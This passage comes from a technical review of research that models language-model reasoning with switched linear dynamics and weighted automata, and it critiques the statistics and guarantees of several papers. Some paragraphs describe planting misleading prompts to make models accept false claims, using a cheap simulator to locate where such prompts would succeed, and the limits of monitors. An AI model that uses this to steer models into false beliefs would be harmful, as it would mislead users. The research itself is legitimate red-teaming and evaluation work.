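where the columns of V are the 40 directions and i is the current regime. Each regime has its own M_i, b_i and amount of noise, and a table of probabilities governs the switches between regimes. A statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters favoured four regimes.

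Carson and Reisizadeh fitted the model with expectation-maximisation. Like Bemporad's PARC, this method alternates between assignment and refitting, but it gives each sentence a probability for every regime instead of assigning it to just one. On held-out sequences, the model explained 68% of the variance in the next state, compared with 51% for a single linear rule. In a separate comparison, reducing four regimes to one lowered the figure from 74% to 58%.

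Some of this gain may come from hindsight. Forward-backward inference, the algorithm that estimates the regimes, normally uses later sentences as well as earlier ones. For example, if a number goes up or down by 1 at random, two regimes, "up" and "down", explain every step perfectly once it has happened but don't help predict the next one.

In the fitted model, the chance of switching depends only on the current regime and not on h, so no boundary in the space of states separates one regime from another, and the regimes are not regions of the network. The recorded vector is only part of the transformer's state, since attention also reads the stored results for every earlier token. Two texts could therefore produce the same vector and continue differently.

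The error has no worst-case bound. The noise follows a normal distribution, which gives every range of states some probability, so even a perfect fit could give only the probability of a bad state, not a proof that one never occurs.

The switched model fit new tasks fairly well, but new language models much less well. When fitted to Llama-2-70B on school mathematics problems, it explained 73% of the variance there, 65% for Llama-2-70B on a different set of questions, and 48% for Mistral-7B on the mathematics problems. The 73% is probably too high, because Carson and Reisizadeh used all the available sequences both to fit and to evaluate the model in this comparison.

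They also tried to predict whether a language model would come to accept a false claim. They inserted misleading prompts into the reasoning of Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B, on twelve themes such as vaccines and conspiracy theories, and asked the language model after each sentence whether the claim was true. Its answers tended to stay near "false" or move sharply to "true". A switched model with three regimes predicted which of the two the language model would be near after 50 sentences, with 88% accuracy for Llama and 85% for Gemma. A small recurrent network reached 68% and 65% in the paper's table, although the text gives baselines as high as 78%. The result is useful for forecasting, but the paper reports no test on themes left out of the fit.

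### What reasoning training changes

*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (Harrasse, Lan and colleagues, 2026) used switched models to compare language models before and after training for reasoning. It studied four pairs of models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on three mathematics datasets and one general knowledge dataset. The researchers too recorded a vector at the end of each sentence, but from a middle or late layer. To reduce the vector's dimension, they trained an encoder, CEBRA, to place neighbouring sentences of a solution close together and unrelated ones far apart. They then fitted a linear rule for each regime by expectation-maximisation.

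The table gives their averages before and after reasoning training. "Distance from random" measures how far the switching probabilities are from choosing every regime equally often, and the paper treats its rise as the most consistent finding. As a check, the last column gives the probability of staying in a regime minus 1/K, where K is the number of regimes.

| Pair | Regimes in use | Chance of staying | Distance from random | Check |
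|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 | 0.40 → 0.60 |
| Qwen, 14B | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 | 0.45 → 0.60 |
| Qwen/QwQ, 32B | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.55 → 0.61 |

The last two columns nearly match, so the distance adds little to the other two measures and gives almost no information about which regime tends to follow which. For the two smaller Qwen pairs, the distance rose because the fit used more regimes, while the chance of staying in the same regime hardly changed.

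Harrasse and colleagues also fixed the number of regimes at five, and the chance of staying in the same regime then rose with reasoning training in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. But they also prove that a fit with too many regimes can split a real one into identical copies, which makes a model appear to switch more often. Five may be too many for the base Qwen models, which could make the comparison unfair to them. The Llama and 32B pairs give the clearest evidence that reasoning training makes regimes last longer, because their number of regimes barely changed.

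Other controls support the finding. On problems that both Qwen-14B models solved, the average stay in a regime rose from 2.9 sentences to 8.7, so the difference does not simply reflect whether the answers were right. Switching explained 4 to 12 percentage points more of the variance than a single linear rule when the sentences were in their real order, but did worse than the single rule when they were shuffled. However, none of the controls accounts for writing style, and a model that spreads the same calculation over more sentences would also stay in one regime for longer.

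Harrasse and colleagues tested whether the regimes affect behaviour by steering a base model with the dynamics of its reasoning-trained partner. Every 20 tokens, their program found the nearest regime, looked up the likeliest next one and adjusted the base model's internal vector accordingly. They used problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. Given eight new attempts with steering, the 1.5B Qwen model solved 60% of these problems from one dataset. The solve rate in the other five settings ranged from 22% to 46%.

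The baseline of zero comes from the same attempts used to select the problems, which exaggerates the effect. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail all eight attempts about two times in three, and would still have a one in three chance of solving it in eight new attempts. A fair test would give the unsteered model eight new attempts and also try steering in random directions, but the paper reports neither.

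Some of the structure carried over to unseen questions. The researchers trained the encoder on one dataset and reused it unchanged on the others, where they fitted the regimes again. Two of the three produced similar regimes, while the hardest mathematics dataset matched less well. Harrasse and colleagues describe their switching system as an approximation of a transformer. They do not bound its error for individual prompts, so the evidence concerns average behaviour.

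### Weighted automata

An automaton is another kind of switched model. In a weighted automaton, each symbol x has a matrix M_x, and the text x1 x2 … xn receives the number

start · M_x1 · M_x2 · … · M_xn · end

where "start" and "end" are fixed vectors. Rabusseau, Li and Precup (2018), in *Connecting Weighted Automata and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning*, proved that such automata compute the same functions of text as a class of linear recurrent networks in which each symbol selects a matrix. The network of Foerster and colleagues fits this form if its state gets one extra entry that always equals 1, so a weighted automaton can compute each of its scores exactly.

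Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, propose a way to extract an automaton from a transformer with a single attention layer. They first rewrite attention as a recurrent calculation that keeps running totals. They then build a large table whose rows are possible beginnings of a text and whose columns are possible endings. Each entry is the network's output for that row's beginning followed by that column's ending.

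If the only symbol is "a" and each one halves the output, the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. Every row of the table is then a multiple of the first, so an automaton with one state reproduces the function. In general, the smallest possible number of states equals the rank of the table, which is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others. If the rank is too large, the method keeps only the most important part of the table.

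The resulting guarantee is stronger than an average over test data because it covers every text up to a chosen length. On each of those texts, the automaton's error is at most a constant times the size of the discarded part. But the table contains the network's output on every text up to twice that length, and anyone who has those outputs can check a property of them directly, without an automaton. The table is also too large to compute for a real vocabulary. With GPT-2's vocabulary and a limit of two tokens, it would have about 6 × 10^18 entries.

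The proof has a gap for longer texts. It bounds the remaining error using the probability that the reference distribution gives to long texts, which works only if the automaton also gives them little weight. The extraction method does not ensure this, because its matrices can contain negative numbers. *Localising Stochasticity in Weighted Automata* (Agarwal and Thakkar, 2026) gives the example of an automaton with one state, a weight of 2 for reading another "a" and a weight of −1 for stopping. These two weights add up to 1, as probabilities should, but the weights of "a", "aa", "aaa" and so on are −2, −4, −8 and so on, and their sum has no limit.

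Agarwal and colleagues also describe a statistical test that uses only samples of a model's output to check whether its distribution of texts is within a distance ε of the one an automaton defines. They state a theorem that, with high probability, the test accepts whenever the distance is below ε and rejects whenever it is above. No finite number of samples can separate distances just below ε from distances just above it, so at best the test can tell distances well below ε from those above it.

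If the distance is below ε, the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of texts differ by at most ε/2. With ε = 0.01, a kind of output that the automaton never produces could still make up 0.5% of the model's output. The number of samples needed also grows almost in proportion to the number of possible texts, which increases exponentially with text length and is about 10^47 for ten GPT-2 tokens. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge the exponential growth and have not run the method on a real transformer.

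Researchers have extracted ordinary automata from small transformers trained on simple artificial languages, such as all strings of 0s and 1s without "000". *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) reports near-perfect agreement when the transformer had learned its language fully, and about 90% when it had not. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) recovered the right automaton whenever the transformer had learned the language. Both papers measured agreement on test strings, so neither proved that the automaton and the transformer agree on every string.

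### Uses that do not need a proof

A fitted model can still help to choose between answers. Harrasse and colleagues built PrefixGuard, which starts four solutions, stops each a quarter of the way through and scores them, giving lower scores to those that have spent more time in regimes associated with wrong answers. It then continues the highest-scoring one, adds some new attempts and picks a final answer. PrefixGuard was more accurate than a majority vote over complete solutions in 11 of 12 settings, and its average gain over all 12 was 4.5 percentage points. The gains are modest and some problem sets were small, but a poor choice here only reduces accuracy.

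Monitoring is harder because failures are usually rare. Suppose one conversation in 100 goes wrong, and a monitor is right about 88% of the conversations that will go wrong and 88% of those that won't. Out of 10,000 conversations, it would catch 88 of the 100 failures but also raise 1,188 false alarms. That may be good enough to choose which conversations a slower check should examine, but not to block flagged conversations automatically.

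Fitted models can also help researchers choose what to test. In *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning*, Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024) extracted a probabilistic automaton from GPT-2. They allowed GPT-2 to complete "The man was trained in" and "The woman was trained in" only with items from a list of fields. They wanted to compare the probabilities for men and women, but these changed considerably with a setting that controls how the software splits words into tokens. Anyone testing GPT-2 for bias in this way should therefore try both values of this setting.

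Carson and Reisizadeh's switched model took less than two hours of processor time to fit, not counting the time spent collecting the states, and it can simulate many lines of reasoning with little computation. A tester could use it to look for points where a misleading prompt is likely to work, then try those prompts on the real language model. Any failure of the real model is a counterexample, even if the simulation was inaccurate. Carson and Reisizadeh did not release their fitted models because attackers could search in the same way.
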